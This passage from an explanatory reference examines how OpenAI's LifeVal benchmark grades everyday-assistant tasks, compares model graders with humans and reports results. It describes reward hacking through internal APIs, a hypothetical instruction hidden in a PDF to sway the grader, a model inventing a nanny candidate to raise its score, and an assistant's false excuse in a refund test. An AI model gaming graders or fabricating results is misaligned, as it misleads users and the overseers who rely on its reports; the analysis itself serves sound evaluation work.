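The small effect of removing the chats could mean that the histories contain little that the tasks require, or that the models fail to find the useful facts in them. To distinguish between these explanations, OpenAI could move a necessary fact from the notes into an old conversation, leave everything else unchanged, and see how far the score falls. Repeating this with longer histories would show whether the amount of irrelevant material affects the score.

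Other tests measure recall more directly. *PersonaBench* asked models questions about a user and gave them a system that searched the user's documents for relevant passages. The models, now old, struggled even when the full set of documents was available. OpenAI tests ChatGPT's own memory with prompts that cannot be answered well without a fact from an earlier chat, such as which underwater camera the user owns. It reports that the 2026 system recalls such facts better than its predecessors.

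The LifeVal experiment shows how much the models depend on the notes. A writer who prepares background for a task does part of an assistant's work by deciding what is relevant and putting it in one place. Some notes may stand in for information that a connected email or bank account would provide in real life, so the help may be less artificial than it looks. But a person who types two sentences into ChatGPT and has never written down their family's needs can expect worse results than the benchmark's users got.

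## How is an answer graded, and what counts as completing a task?

A LifeVal attempt normally ends when the model sends its final reply. OpenAI cuts off any attempt that lasts eight hours, and GPT-5.2 sometimes used up its text allowance before writing an answer. Two automated graders, both using GPT-5.6, then examine the attempt. The primary grader scores how much of the task the model completed, and the hack grader checks for cheating. The result is a *reward* between 0 and 1.

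### What the primary grader sees

According to Yang and colleagues, the primary grader receives the prompt, relevant past chats and memories, the rubric with the points available for each item, the model's final reply, any files the model created, and a "backend state diff". The diff shows how the environment's records changed between the start and end of the attempt. For example, if the model booked a doctor's appointment and emailed the clinic, the diff would show a new appointment and a sent message.

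The grader can therefore check the model's claims. It is instructed to score each rubric item separately using only the evidence supplied, to confirm that any file the model claims to have made exists, and to give credit only for actions the model completed. If the model reports submitting a form but the site has no record of it, it should get no points for the submission.

The list does not include a record of the model's clicks and searches, so the primary grader mostly judges the result, not how the model reached it. The list also omits the writer's reference files and extra notes. OpenAI may include some of this material with the prompt. If it doesn't, the grader has information such as a child's nut allergy only if it appears in the rubric or the chats. A criterion such as "the meals suit the child" would then be hard to score, while "no meal contains nuts" would be easy.

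Facts from the web pose a similar problem. The model searches a stored copy of the web, but OpenAI does not freeze that copy, so pages can change between attempts. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that this can change scores on tasks that rely on browsing. For example, a model that correctly reports the current fare for a flight might lose marks if the rubric gives last spring's fare.

### The hack grader and the zero-score rule

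*Reward hacking* means getting a high score by exploiting the test instead of doing the task. LifeVal's hack grader checks whether a model used the environment's internal APIs, which is one form of reward hacking. An API lets one program request data or actions from another. A model that found an internal API might write a finished booking directly into a stand-in site's records without using the booking page. The diff would show a booking, and the primary grader might award full points.

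If the hack grader detects this, the whole attempt scores 0. Yang and colleagues explain that real sites are unlikely to leave such channels open, so a model that depends on them has not shown it could do the job for a real user.

新智元 describes a broader rule, under which any attempted shortcut through backend code scores 0. The paper's wording is narrower but not entirely clear. It tells the grader to detect "successful" hacking, but then counts any access to an internal API as hacking. The penalty would probably apply to a request that only read data, but not to one that the site blocked.

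Other tricks fall outside this definition. For instance, a model could hide an instruction in a PDF for the grader to award full points, and the primary grader would have to ignore it. Yang and colleagues do not list the hack grader's evidence, but it presumably includes a record of the model's actions, because reading data through an API might not show up in the reply or the diff.

### How the criteria are written

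For each criterion in the rubric, the task writer marks where the model can find the information needed to meet that criterion, such as a reference file, a past chat or the web. Another task writer then checks the task for accuracy, realism and completeness. A lead reviewer considers whether the task is difficult enough and whether the supplied information is enough to complete it, and a third reviewer signs it off.

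OpenAI also uses models to test the rubrics. One model attempts the task, and a second sorts the failures into problems with the rubric, the prompt or context, the environment, or the model itself. The second model can also propose corrections, which human reviewers accept or reject. This is a good way to find criteria that depend on information the model wasn't given. However, a criterion that is fair but too hard for current models can look much like an unfair one, and reviewers who confuse the two will make the benchmark easier.

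Because writers marked the source of the information, Yang and colleagues could compare how often a model met criteria that relied on different sources. The model, which they do not name, met 55.8% of criteria that relied only on the writer's extra notes, 47.8% of those that relied only on memories, and 33.3% of those that relied only on past chats. Recent models have average rewards of 73% or more at the xhigh setting. If the unnamed model was one of them, it probably did considerably better on criteria that needed none of this personal information.

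The paper also reports a direct test of whether the model can find facts in old chats. When OpenAI moved the facts from the notes into past conversations, the success rate on the note-based criteria fell from 55.8% to 41.5%. Overall performance fell about as much as when OpenAI deleted the notes. The facts were still available in the chats, so this result supports 新智元's conclusion that models struggle to find details in long histories.

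A model can earn a point for a chat-based criterion without reading the chat. Yang and colleagues inspected the chat-based criteria that the model always met. In every case, the fact was also available elsewhere in the task, or the model could have guessed it from the conversation titles.

### From points to a reward

Yang and colleagues do not give a formula for the reward, but they describe enough of the parts to suggest one. Each rubric item has a number of available points, they report rubric grades as percentages, and they calculate the failure rate as 1 minus the reward. The simplest formula that fits is:

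reward = points earned ÷ points available, or 0 if the hack grader detects hacking

An attempt that earned 15 of 20 points would have a reward of 0.75 and count as a failure of 0.25.

This formula gives partial credit. 박 considered that possible but could not confirm it. The scores for single tasks that 杨 quotes make partial credit very likely: 93.1% for finding a kindergarten, 98.0% for organising flood volunteers, and 90.4% for the diabetic parent's meals. If every attempt scored either 0 or 1, these averages would require at least 29, 49 and 52 attempts, respectively. OpenAI could have run that many, but partial credit is a much simpler explanation.

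OpenAI has not published whether a single LifeVal rubric item can earn part of its points. Yang and colleagues use the term "win rate" for criteria, which suggests that the model either meets a criterion or does not. But a grader that scores each item against its available points could award one point out of three. *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence* (2026) contains instructions for a different automated judge that uses both methods. The judge scores hard rules 0 or 1 and matters of quality from 0 to 100, with 60 for work that is adequate but has noticeable omissions. OpenAI also has not published how writers decide what each LifeVal item is worth, or whether a serious error can lose the answer more points than the item carries.

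### What completion means

LifeVal has no published pass mark. An attempt fully completes a task if it earns every point in the rubric and the hack grader finds no hacking. Anything less is partial completion, even if the form was submitted or the tickets were bought. Two attempts at a benefits application could therefore receive the same reward even if one submitted a form with a wrong phone number and the other filled in the form perfectly but never submitted it.

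A grader might reasonably require an answer to provide a usable product, complete the requested action, respect the user's constraints, and get the facts right. The published material confirms some of these more fully than others.

The grader can confirm completed actions most clearly, because it has the diff and is not allowed to give credit for an action that the model only claims to have taken. For products, the paper confirms that the grader checks whether a file exists. The rubric determines whether the grader also checks that a medical summary is clear enough for a doctor to use. *DUET* (2026) has a stricter grader for spreadsheet work, which must give 0 out of 10 to a run that saved no usable workbook, however polished the reply. LifeVal's grader scores items separately, so a model that never made the PDF could still earn points for a good summary in its reply if the rubric had separate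 items for the content and the file.

Stated constraints, such as a price limit, are easy to turn into rubric items. Some unstated constraints also count, because certain criteria depend on facts found only in the user's chats, memories or notes. The published material does not confirm any general limits on how the model may behave during a task. If a model disclosed private family matters, as one assistant did in the refund test by Vals AI, the diff might show the messages, but the model would lose points only if the rubric's writer had included a criterion about privacy.

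Factual errors reduce the reward, though an error on a subject that the rubric does not cover may not. Among the types of failure, "incorrect information or recommendation" varied least in frequency from model to model. This category combines false statements with unsuitable advice, so it does not show how often the models get a fact wrong. Yang and colleagues also report that models often miss key information in personal conversations.

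### Good alternatives, questions and approval

A rubric that lists conditions can accept several good kindergartens. But the writer knows which school their own child attended, and may include conditions that only that school meets. If a model then lost points for choosing another suitable school, the model OpenAI uses to review failures could attribute the loss to the rubric.

The paper does not describe how LifeVal grades a model that asks the user a justified question or stops for approval before a payment or submission. It also doesn't mention a simulated user who could reply. Under the grading rules it does describe, a model could lose points for being cautious. Suppose a model fills in the Texas food-assistance form, notices that two payslips don't match, and asks the user to confirm the income before submitting. The site would have a draft but no application, so the model would lose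 any points for submitting it, even though a careful human helper might have done the same.

Writers can prevent this by authorising the submission in the prompt, or by awarding the points for a complete draft and a clear request for approval. Whether they did so affects how to interpret the newest model's results. Yang and colleagues found that "Required action not completed" and "Reported inability to find or verify information" became more common with GPT-6 Astra, which they call their most aligned model yet. They connect these failures with alignment and with decisions about where to stop, but publish no examples. If many of these failures were sensible pauses, LifeVal understates how useful the model is, and training a model to raise its LifeVal score could make it less careful with people's money.

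### A worked example: the search for a nanny

The parent's request for three nanny candidates sets only a few conditions, and real employers often want more. The employer in *Full-Time Nanny / Family Assistant*, an undated job advert, also wants three references, a criminal background check, a driving licence and a reliable car. A rubric could fairly include such conditions only if the model had a way to learn about them.

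Suppose the test site has 40 résumés, five of which meet all the parent's conditions. In the notes, the parent adds that the nanny must be free until 6 p.m. on weekdays, and asks the model to save the chosen résumés in the site's shortlist folder so the other parent can read them. The rubric in this table is an illustration written for this reference, not one from OpenAI.

| Criterion | Points | What it tests | Main evidence |
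|---|---:|---|---|
| 1. Each candidate has a résumé on the site | 3 | Correct facts | Reply, compared with the rubric's list of résumés |
| 2. Each has a current CPR certificate | 3 | Stated constraint | The same |
| 3. Each has first-aid training | 3 | Stated constraint | The same |
| 4. None of them smokes | 3 | Stated constraint | The same |
| 5. Each charges $25 to $30 an hour | 3 | Stated constraint | The same |
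| 6. Each is free until 6 p.m. on weekdays | 3 | Constraint found only in the notes | The same |
| 7. All three résumés are in the shortlist folder | 3 | Completed action | State diff |
| 8. The reply gives correct contact details and a reason for each choice | 2 | Usable product | Reply |
| 9. The model has not contacted any candidate | 2 | Unstated limit on conduct | State diff |
| **Total** | **25** | | |

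The first seven criteria are worth one point per candidate, while the last two are all or nothing. The rubric includes a list of all 40 résumés with the relevant facts about each. The grader needs this list because the evidence it receives, as Yang and colleagues describe it, does not include the résumés themselves. Any three of the five suitable candidates would earn full points, so ten different shortlists are equally good.

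In a full answer, the model chooses three of the five, saves their résumés, explains its choices, and gives correct contact details, without contacting anyone. This answer earns 25 points and a reward of 1.

In a partly correct answer, two candidates meet every condition, so the parent can interview them. The parent still needs a third, because the other candidate has an expired CPR certificate and charges $34 an hour. The model also writes that it saved the résumés, but the folder is empty. The answer loses one point for the certificate, one for the rate and three for the folder, which leaves 20 points and a reward of 0.80.

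The model finds and saves two suitable résumés, then makes up a third person with perfect qualifications. It earns two points on each of the first seven criteria. It loses both points for the reply because the contact details are false, but earns two for not contacting anyone. The total is 16 points, which gives a reward of 0.64.

In an example of reward hacking, the model finds an internal API that returns every résumé as a table, and uses it to choose three ideal candidates. The primary grader might award all 25 points, but the hack grader detects the API request, so the reward is 0.

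The results depend heavily on whether an item can earn part of its points:

| Attempt | Reward with one point per candidate | Reward if every item is all or nothing |
|---|---:|---:|
| Full answer | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Partly correct answer | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| Invented candidate | 0.64 | 0.08 |
| Reward hacking | 0 | 0 |

In the second column, the model fails each of the first eight criteria because of the invented person, so it earns only the two points for not contacting anyone. Both methods are compatible with what OpenAI has published.

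Scoring each item separately can also produce a high reward for a useless result. Suppose one candidate has no CPR certificate, another has no first-aid training, and the third smokes. The model would lose only three points and score 0.88, although the parent could not hire any of them. The writer could fix this by putting most of the points on one criterion requiring each candidate to meet all the conditions.

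The rubric gives only a weak incentive for honesty. A model that found two suitable candidates, saved them and admitted that it had no third would earn 18 points, or 0.72. If it invented a third, it would score 0.64 if the grader noticed and 0.96 if not. Inventing a candidate would therefore raise the average score if the grader missed more than a quarter of inventions. Whether it misses that many depends on how reliable GPT-5.6 is as a grader, but a rubric writer can strengthen the incentive for honesty by deducting more points for a false candidate than for a missing one.

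LifeVal gives the lowest possible reward to the attempt that used the API, because the same method would probably fail on a real recruitment site. For the parent, though, that attempt may be as good as the full answer, and it is certainly better than a shortlist that includes a nanny who doesn't exist.

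## How far can a model be trusted to grade everyday tasks?

In the nanny example, inventing a third candidate raises a model's expected score only if the grader misses more than a quarter of such inventions. Neither 新智元 nor 박 reports how often LifeVal's graders agree with people. Papers introducing other tests of everyday and office work have compared model graders with human ones, and some have planted errors to see how many a grader catches.

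### Why everyday answers are hard to grade

*EverydayBench* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a request for a backpacking bag under $75. Dozens of bags might qualify, and a correct recommendation becomes wrong if the shop raises the price to $80 the next morning.

An answer can also look complete but be wrong. In one EverydayBench task, the model has to find the next meeting of each of eight machine-learning conferences. GPT-5.6 Luna answered that CVPR 2027 would be in Nashville, but the page it cited lists Seattle. The model had apparently reused the city of an earlier meeting. A grader can't detect this error from the answer's wording and has to check the cited page.

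Stronger models tend to make subtler errors. When a bookstore wanted sourced ideas for attracting newsletter readers, Claude Opus 5.5 proposed rewarding referrals with anything from a public thank-you to store credit. The page it cited mentioned only the thank-you. Overstating what a source says in this way was the most common research fault Huang and colleagues found among four high-scoring systems.

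LifeVal has a further difficulty, because GPT-5.6 is both the grader and one of the five models under test.

### How often graders agree with people

The simplest measure is the share of decisions on which the model and a person agree, but it flatters a grader when most answers are right. If 90% of answers meet a criterion, a grader that passes everything will agree with a careful person 90% of the time. Researchers therefore also report Cohen's kappa (κ), which corrects for chance:

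κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

A κ of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more than chance would produce.

*ShellBench* (2026) contains 100 everyday tasks, such as reconciling expenses and booking venues. A model grades 90 of them, and programs check the other ten. To make grading easier for the model, the researchers wrote each criterion as one short statement that is either true or false. Human annotators then made 290 of the same grading decisions without seeing the model's verdicts, and reached a consensus on 278. The model agreed with the consensus on 250 of those 278 (89.9%), with a κ of 0.75.

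The model passed 12 of the 76 criteria that the annotators marked as failed, about one in six, and failed 16 of the 202 that they marked as passed. These errors nearly cancel out, so the model passed 198 criteria in the sample, close to the annotators' 202. An average over many criteria can therefore be about right even when many individual verdicts are wrong.

A model's grade for a whole task is less reliable than its grade for a single criterion. If a task had eight criteria and the model had a 90% chance of grading each one correctly, independent of the others, it would get all eight right only 43% of the time. The true figure is probably higher, since errors tend to cluster on difficult tasks, but *ShellBench* did not compare grades for whole tasks.

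In *CoworkerBench* (2026), a test of agents in a simulated workplace, human reviewers agreed with the grader on 93.1% of checks without having seen its verdicts. The κ was 0.71, lower than ShellBench's despite the higher raw agreement, because the agreement expected by chance was also higher. By the formula above, it was about 76% in CoworkerBench, compared with 60% in ShellBench.

Agreement is harder to reach on questions of quality, such as whether a recommendation weighs the user's priorities sensibly. In EverydayBench, two annotators and the usual grader, GPT-5.4, each scored 72 parts of answers from 1 to 5. Huang and colleagues measured agreement with a version of κ that treats 4 against 5 as a smaller disagreement than 1 against 5. The annotators' κ with each other was 0.64, and GPT-5.4's average κ with them was 0.63.

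The model was therefore about as good as a second human grader, although the humans often disagreed with each other. LifeVal partly avoids this problem by making the task writer the authority on what counts as a good result. This suggests that the most informative test of its grader would be to compare GPT-5.6's marks with the writers' marks on a sample of attempts at their own tasks.

### Checking claims against web pages

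EverydayBench has 77 tasks written by people, with an average of 7.6 success criteria each. At least three people agree on the criteria for each task before any model attempts it. The criteria do not name a correct answer. Grading combines three methods.

In one task, the model being tested must recommend one to three studio apartments. A program recalculates the monthly cost and the cash needed to move in, and checks whether both are under the user's limits. A model then opens the listing pages that the answer cites and checks whether they support the rent and the availability date. If a page won't open, the claim counts as unverified, not false. Finally, GPT-5.4 reads the answer along with these findings and scores each part of it from 1 to 5, using written descriptions of what deserves a 1, a 3 and a 5.

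The overall score is a weighted average of these marks divided by 5, and an answer in the wrong format gets 0. Because the scale starts at 1, a missing part still adds a fifth of its weight to the score if the format is right, so EverydayBench scores can't be compared directly with LifeVal's.

To test the source checks, Huang and colleagues planted 472 errors in answers whose claims had matched their sources. They compared the full method with a grader that had the same rubric but no findings from the program or the web pages.

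| Planted error | Number | Caught with the rubric only | Caught with the full method |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Citation replaced with a page on a different site | 116 | 99.1% | 97.4% |
| Citation replaced with another page on the same site | 117 | 86.3% | 88.9% |
| One value changed, such as a price | 120 | 67.5% | 85.8% |
| A name replaced | 119 | 79.8% | 90.8% |
| **All errors** | **472** | **83.1%** | **90.7%** |

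The source checks helped most with changed values, the kind of error that can spoil a flight booking or a benefits form. Without the checks, the grader missed about a third of the changed values and a fifth of the changed names. Inventing a nanny would be worthwhile at a miss rate of one in four, which falls between those two rates. LifeVal's grader could miss fewer errors if the rubric lists the correct facts, as it does in the nanny example, or more if the rubric omits them.

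The full method also raised false alarms, flagging 14 of 120 unaltered claims. At these rates, if an agent made 1,000 claims and 100 were false, the checker would catch about 91 of the false claims and wrongly flag about 105 true ones, so more than half of its warnings would be mistaken. These mistakes do limited damage in EverydayBench, because a warning informs the final score but does not automatically fail the answer. The researchers did not run the unaltered claims through the rubric-only grader, so we don't know whether that grader raised fewer false alarms.

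### A stable score can still be wrong

Model graders can give different marks to the same answer on different occasions. Huang and colleagues graded one agent's 77 answers five times, and the average stayed between 85.5% and 86.3%. They also took 50 saved answers from various runs and graded each five times with three methods:

| Grading method | Average score | Typical variation between repeats (standard deviation) |
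|---|---:|---:|
| One general instruction to judge the answer | 61.0% | 4.5 points |
| The task's own rubric | 66.7% | 2.6 points |
| Rubric, program tests and source checks | 50.1% | 1.4 points |

Rubrics made grading much more consistent, which supports LifeVal's decision to use them. Random variation in grading would hardly affect LifeVal's headline figure anyway. If each task's score varied by 2.6 points, the average of 169 tasks would vary by only about 0.2.

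The average scores are more worrying, because the same answers earned 66.7% from a grader with only the rubric and 50.1% when it also had evidence about their accuracy. Some of the difference may come from claims wrongly flagged as false, or from pages that had changed since the model read them. But some of it is probably because the grader with only the rubric accepted false claims, and averaging over more tasks would not remove that kind of error.

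The 17-point gap does not apply directly to LifeVal, because LifeVal's grader also sees the model's files and the record of changes. That evidence is less useful for checking a claim about a school's opening hours or a medicine's side effects, unless the rubric contains the correct information.

### How quickly answers go out of date

EverydayBench checks answers against live web pages, so an answer can lose marks as it gets older. Huang and colleagues saved a full set of answers and graded it again later. The average score fell from 69.0% to 63.0% after 20 days and to 61.4% after 30, because prices, availability and other details on the web had changed.

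This is useful to somebody who asks an assistant to compare apartments and acts on the answer a month later, but it would complicate comparing an old model with a new one. The researchers therefore also ran three agents afresh, 30 days apart, and graded each set of answers immediately. The scores did not systematically fall, and the agents' ranking by average score stayed the same. On individual tasks, the results of 43 of 342 comparisons between agents changed between runs.

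LifeVal's stand-in sites largely avoid this problem, but they make it harder to measure whether a model notices that a page is old. A careful assistant would check the date on a list of school fees, or warn that a fare might change before the user could book. On sites that never change, a model gets credit for this only if the writer included it in the rubric.

*The AI Consumer Index (ACE)* (2025) also checks answers against retrieved web pages, using 400 test cases that its developers keep hidden. When they published it in December 2025, the best model scored 56.1%, and no model reached 50% on shopping. Models often made up key details such as prices. Those models are now old, so their scores are weak evidence about current assistants, but the method still suits questions whose answers depend on public facts. Keeping the cases hidden makes it harder for model developers to train on them,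 though it stops outsiders from finding mistakes in the criteria.

Both methods depend on the quality of the pages. A shop's website can give the wrong price, and a model that repeats it will pass. Public pages also can't be used to check private facts, such as a child's allergy or the balance on a credit card.

### Inspecting what changed, or asking an expert

A grader can also check what a model changed instead of trusting the model's own account. VibeLifeBench, a benchmark from August 2026, does this by inspecting the end state of a simulated world. LifeVal applies the same idea with its record of changes.

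Checking the records of a simulated world works well for grading bookings, forms and payments, but less well for advice. A clinic's calendar can show that the model chose a dentist, but not whether the dentist is good. Somebody also has to build the simulated world, and the grader can only inspect what it records. If the model booked three appointments and then cancelled two, the final calendar might look perfect even though two clinics had turned other patients away.

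Experts compare finished work for *GDPval* without knowing who or what produced each piece. An experienced nurse might notice a dangerous omission in a care plan even if nobody had thought to include it in a rubric. But a preference only shows which of two pieces is better, not whether either is good enough to use.

Expert grading of LifeVal would also be slow. Running 22 combinations of model and reasoning setting twice on each of 169 tasks produces 7,436 attempts. Grading them at 20 minutes each would take nearly 2,500 hours.

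| Benchmark | What the grader relies on | What it gains | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|---|
| LifeVal | A user's rubric, files and a record of changes | Can grade private needs and completed actions | Facts outside the rubric are hard to check |
| EverydayBench | Program tests, live pages and scored judgments | Catches more false details | False alarms, and scores that fall as pages change |
| AI Consumer Index | Retrieved web pages | Catches invented prices and similar claims | Cannot confirm private facts from public pages |
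| VibeLifeBench | The end state of a simulated world | Does not depend on the model's account | Misses advice and harm that leave no trace |
| GDPval | Blind comparison by experts | Can notice faults nobody anticipated | Expensive, and only ranks the work |

### When the grader is also being tested

A model may give higher grades to answers written in its own style. It may also make the same mistakes as the model it is grading. For instance, a grader that wrongly placed CVPR 2027 in Nashville would probably accept that answer if it were not given the conference page.

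Some evidence suggests that model graders don't strongly favour models from their own developer. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 graded EverydayBench, yet two Anthropic models, Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1, tied for first, each passing 54.5% of tasks, compared with 49.4% for the best OpenAI models. This makes a strong preference for OpenAI's models unlikely, though a weak one could still have narrowed the gap. In CoworkerBench, replacing the grader with one from another model family left 178 of 180 verdicts unchanged.

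Huang and colleagues also tried GPT-5.6 Sol, another version of the model that LifeVal uses, as a grader. When it scored the quality of answers, its average κ with the annotators was 0.66, higher than the 0.57 between the annotators themselves. When it checked claims against web pages, its κ was 0.68, well below the annotators' 0.89. Judging an answer's usefulness may therefore be less of a problem for GPT-5.6 than checking whether a source supports a claim.

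None of these tests shows how GPT-5.6 grades its own answers. A general preference for OpenAI models would inflate LifeVal's scores but have little effect on its ranking, because all five ranked models are OpenAI's. A preference for GPT-5.6 could change the order at the top, where GPT-6 Astra leads it by only 0.6 points at the xhigh setting, according to the results 박 extracted from OpenAI's charts.

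OpenAI could test this by grading a few hundred of the same attempts with a model from another developer. It could run a model with downloadable weights on its own computers, which would avoid the privacy problems of sending users' health and financial records to a competitor.

### What a completion score can miss

Even an accurate grader measures only what the rubric covers. In the refund test by Vals AI, no honest assistant could get the money back, so a score for completing the task would have been zero for all six assistants.

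The models behaved very differently. Claude Opus 5.5 sent eight messages in twelve simulated weeks, while Grok 4.7 sent 187. GPT-6 Astra asked the rail regulator about the user's legal rights, then sent 14 messages to free legal clinics at universities. Fable 5.1 gave a false excuse about the mother's illness, and if any organisation had accepted it and paid, the lie would have raised Fable's completion score.

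The user had told the assistants to "Try everything possible" and then could not be reached, so some persistence was reasonable. Anyone who gives such an instruction is taking a risk. Each assistant had only one run, so the test cannot show how often any of them would behave this way. But Vals AI could see the differences between the assistants because it kept full transcripts.

ShellBench has separate safety criteria meant to catch such problems. 林 (2026) reports in the Taiwanese news article *頂尖AI代理處理日常瑣事力不從心 測試顯示失敗率破三成* that 15.7% of attempts broke at least one safety rule. When the task involved paying bills, 40.3% of attempts recommended a duplicate or incorrect payment. In a task involving bank credentials, 18.6% failed to recognise and withhold a security token. An assistant that makes such a mistake could do its user more harm than good, even if it does everything else correctly.

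Safety is also hard to grade. In the *ShellBench* comparison with humans, annotators confirmed 81 of the 84 safety passes they checked but only 10 of the 17 failures. So some of the reported violations are probably false alarms, although 17 cases are too few to estimate how many.

Other harms can't be seen even in a full transcript of one attempt. Mireshghallah found that agents tend to choose more expensive options for wealthier users, but this shows up only when someone repeats the request with a different user profile and compares the choices.

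Some differences might be good personalization, since a wealthier traveller may be happy to pay for a shorter journey. But some agents responded to wealth even when the user had explicitly asked for the cheapest option, which personalization does not justify. Hiding personal details did not reliably help. When Mireshghallah hid information other than finances, the effect stayed the same or grew, by up to 40% for insurance, as agents relied more on the remaining clues. More capable models were no better, and Claude Opus 4.8 showed the largest effect, so higher completion scores do not guarantee that this problem will go away.

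OpenAI could test whether a user's finances affect the model's choices by running LifeVal's shopping and travel tasks twice, changing only the finances. The task writer could still set the criteria, but OpenAI would score each choice and also compare the two.

### The case for LifeVal's approach

LifeVal's grader has the advantage of criteria from somebody who has lived with the decision, which web pages and outside experts can't provide. The rubric's separate items also let the grader answer narrower questions than "Is this a good answer?"

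Model graders are also fast enough to use during development. If OpenAI changes how a model uses a browser, it can run the tasks again and compare the scores without hundreds of hours of expert time. Consistent grading errors matter less for comparing versions than for judging how good a model is in absolute terms. If a grader scores both versions five points too high, the scores will still show which is better.

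Cost is a weak reason not to check the model's grades against human grades. At 20 minutes per attempt and $50 an hour, having people grade one attempt at each of the 169 tasks would take about 56 hours and cost about $2,800. According to 박, OpenAI estimates that a single attempt by GPT-6 Astra at the max setting costs $20.04, so running all 169 tasks once costs about $3,400. Having people grade every attempt would be impractical, but grading an occasional sample would cost less than one run of the benchmark.

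The separate check for reward hacking is one of the strongest parts of LifeVal's design, because it sets how cheating will be counted before the results come in. Any attempt in which the check detects hacking scores 0. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, showed how much this choice can matter when it tried to measure the length of software task that GPT-5.6 Sol could complete half the time, based on how long the task would take a skilled person. The result was either 11.3 hours or more than 270, depending on how METR counted cheating.

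The rule may matter less for newer models. Cawley (2026) reports in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* that the latest OpenAI and Anthropic models are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. The rule is still important for comparisons with older models.

The hack grader can make mistakes too. It might miss a new trick, or give 0 to a model that followed a link an ordinary user could have opened. In its guidance on outside evaluations, OpenAI advises evaluators to explain how they checked for reward hacking. For LifeVal, the most useful figures would be how many of each model's attempts the hack grader set to 0, and how many of those decisions a person confirmed. Because the average reward is about 0.8, wrongly giving 0 to one attempt in a hundred would lower the overall score by about 0.8 points, more than the gap between GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra.

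## What does a score of 80% mean?

GPT-6 Astra's 80.6% is an average of averages. According to 박, who extracted the figures from OpenAI's charts, the company averages a model's rewards over its attempts at each task, then averages the 169 results with equal weight and multiplies by 100:

average reward = 100 × (1/169) × Σᵢ [(1/nᵢ) × Σⱼ rᵢⱼ]

Here rᵢⱼ is the reward, between 0 and 1, for attempt j at task i, and nᵢ is the number of attempts at that task. Suppose a model makes two attempts at one task, earning 1 and 0.6, and four attempts at another, earning 0.5 each time. The task averages are 0.8 and 0.5, so the score is 65%. Pooling all six attempts would give 60%, because the second task would count twice as much as the first.

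Equal weighting also means an application for food assistance counts the same as a pair of theatre tickets. OpenAI used prices to plan how many tasks each activity should have, but not to calculate the score. An average reward of 80% therefore doesn't mean that a model can do 80% of the $1.7 trillion worth of help in OpenAI's estimate.

### One average, several kinds of assistant

Three imaginary models could all score 80%:

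| Model | Rewards | Average reward | Attempts that fully complete the task |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| A | 1 on four tasks out of five, and always 0 on the fifth | 80% | 80% |
| B | 0.8 on every attempt at every task | 80% | 0% |
| C | On every task, 1 in four attempts out of five and 0 in the other | 80% | 80% |

A user could learn which jobs model A is bad at and do those without it. Model C is harder to rely on, because a request that worked one day may fail the next. Model B falls a fifth short on every task. That may be fine for a meal plan with one dull dinner, but not for a benefits form if the unfinished part is submitting it.

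GPT-6 Astra's average reward of 0.806 means that it fully completed at most 80.6% of its attempts, counting each task equally, but the true share could be anything below that. If an attempt needed a reward of only 0.7 to pass, more than 35% of attempts must have passed, because perfect rewards on 35% and rewards just under 0.7 on the rest would average less than 0.806. Every attempt could also have passed.

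OpenAI uses a pass mark of 70% in LifeSciBench, a set of 750 life science research tasks. OpenAI's *Introducing LifeSciBench* (2026) distinguishes the score, which gives partial credit, from the pass rate. GPT-Rosalind, the better of the two models it compares, passed 36.1% of the time. On 109 tasks, GPT-Rosalind earned at least half the available reward but had a pass rate below 20%. OpenAI explains that a model may find the relevant evidence and still miss a key constraint or leave a calculation incomplete.

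An answer to an everyday task can be mostly good and still miss something important, as when a shortlist of otherwise excellent nannies includes nobody with first-aid training. EverydayBench has a strict rule for passing, and no model passed more than 54.5% of its tasks, although one agent's answers had an average score of about 86%. OpenAI has not published a pass rate for LifeVal.

### The results

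All five models in OpenAI's main chart ran at the xhigh setting. 박 calculated the gains from unrounded scores, so some differ slightly from what the rounded scores would give.

| Model | Release date | Average reward | Gain over previous model |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| GPT-5.2 | 11 December 2025 | 49.3% | – |
| GPT-5.4 | 5 March 2026 | 73.0% | 23.8 points |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 April 2026 | 77.4% | 4.4 points |
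| GPT-5.6 | 9 July 2026 | 80.0% | 2.5 points |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 September 2026 | 80.6% | 0.6 points |

Three quarters of the total improvement came in one step, from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4. Yang and colleagues attribute the higher rewards since GPT-5.2 to better training on computer use, browser use and connectors, but don't separate the effect of each. Some of the gain could instead come from later models reaching the end of the task, since GPT-5.2 was the only model that ran out of text allowance before giving a final answer.

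Later gains had to be smaller in points because less reward was left to earn, but they also shrank as a share of what was left. GPT-5.4 lost about 47% less reward than its predecessor, GPT-5.5 about 16% less, GPT-5.6 about 11% less, and GPT-6 Astra only 3% less.

The reasoning setting now matters more than the choice between the two newest models in the chart. At max, GPT-5.6 scores 82.6% and GPT-6 Astra 82.5%, which reverses their order. The estimated cost per attempt is $9.65 for GPT-5.6 and $20.04 for GPT-6 Astra. At equal settings, Astra costs 1.9 to 2.4 times as much, and OpenAI writes in the caption that GPT-5.6 performs similarly at about half the cost.

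These are estimates of what a developer would pay to run the model through OpenAI's API, and a ChatGPT subscriber pays differently. Still, $20 is a lot for one attempt, nearly half of the about $43 that respondents in OpenAI's survey would pay, on average, for a year's help with one category of activity.

The chart leaves out several models that were already available when OpenAI announced LifeVal, including GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6.1 Sol. It includes GPT-5.6 but doesn't specify which of its three versions. OpenAI has since released GPT-6.2 Astra, and the launch page, *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, lists better computer use among the improvements. As of early December 2026, no LifeVal score was known for GPT-6.2 Astra or for any other company's model.

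### Scores for single tasks

杨 quotes scores for three tasks, ranging from 90.4% for the diabetic parent's meals to 98.0% for the flood volunteers. All three are well above the average, but 杨 does not say which model earned them. If it was GPT-6 Astra, the other 166 tasks must average about 80.4%, and some must be far lower to offset high scores like these.

Scores for whole areas, such as health or personal finance, would be more useful to somebody deciding what to delegate, but OpenAI's paper doesn't report any. A serious weakness could easily go unnoticed in the overall average. If LifeVal has about four tasks on government services, as the original plan suggests, a model could score zero on all of them and lose only 2.4 points overall.

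### What the models get wrong

Yang and colleagues divide each model's failure rate among several types of failure. The rate measures lost reward, not the number of failed attempts. It was 50.7% for GPT-5.2 and 19.4% for GPT-6 Astra.

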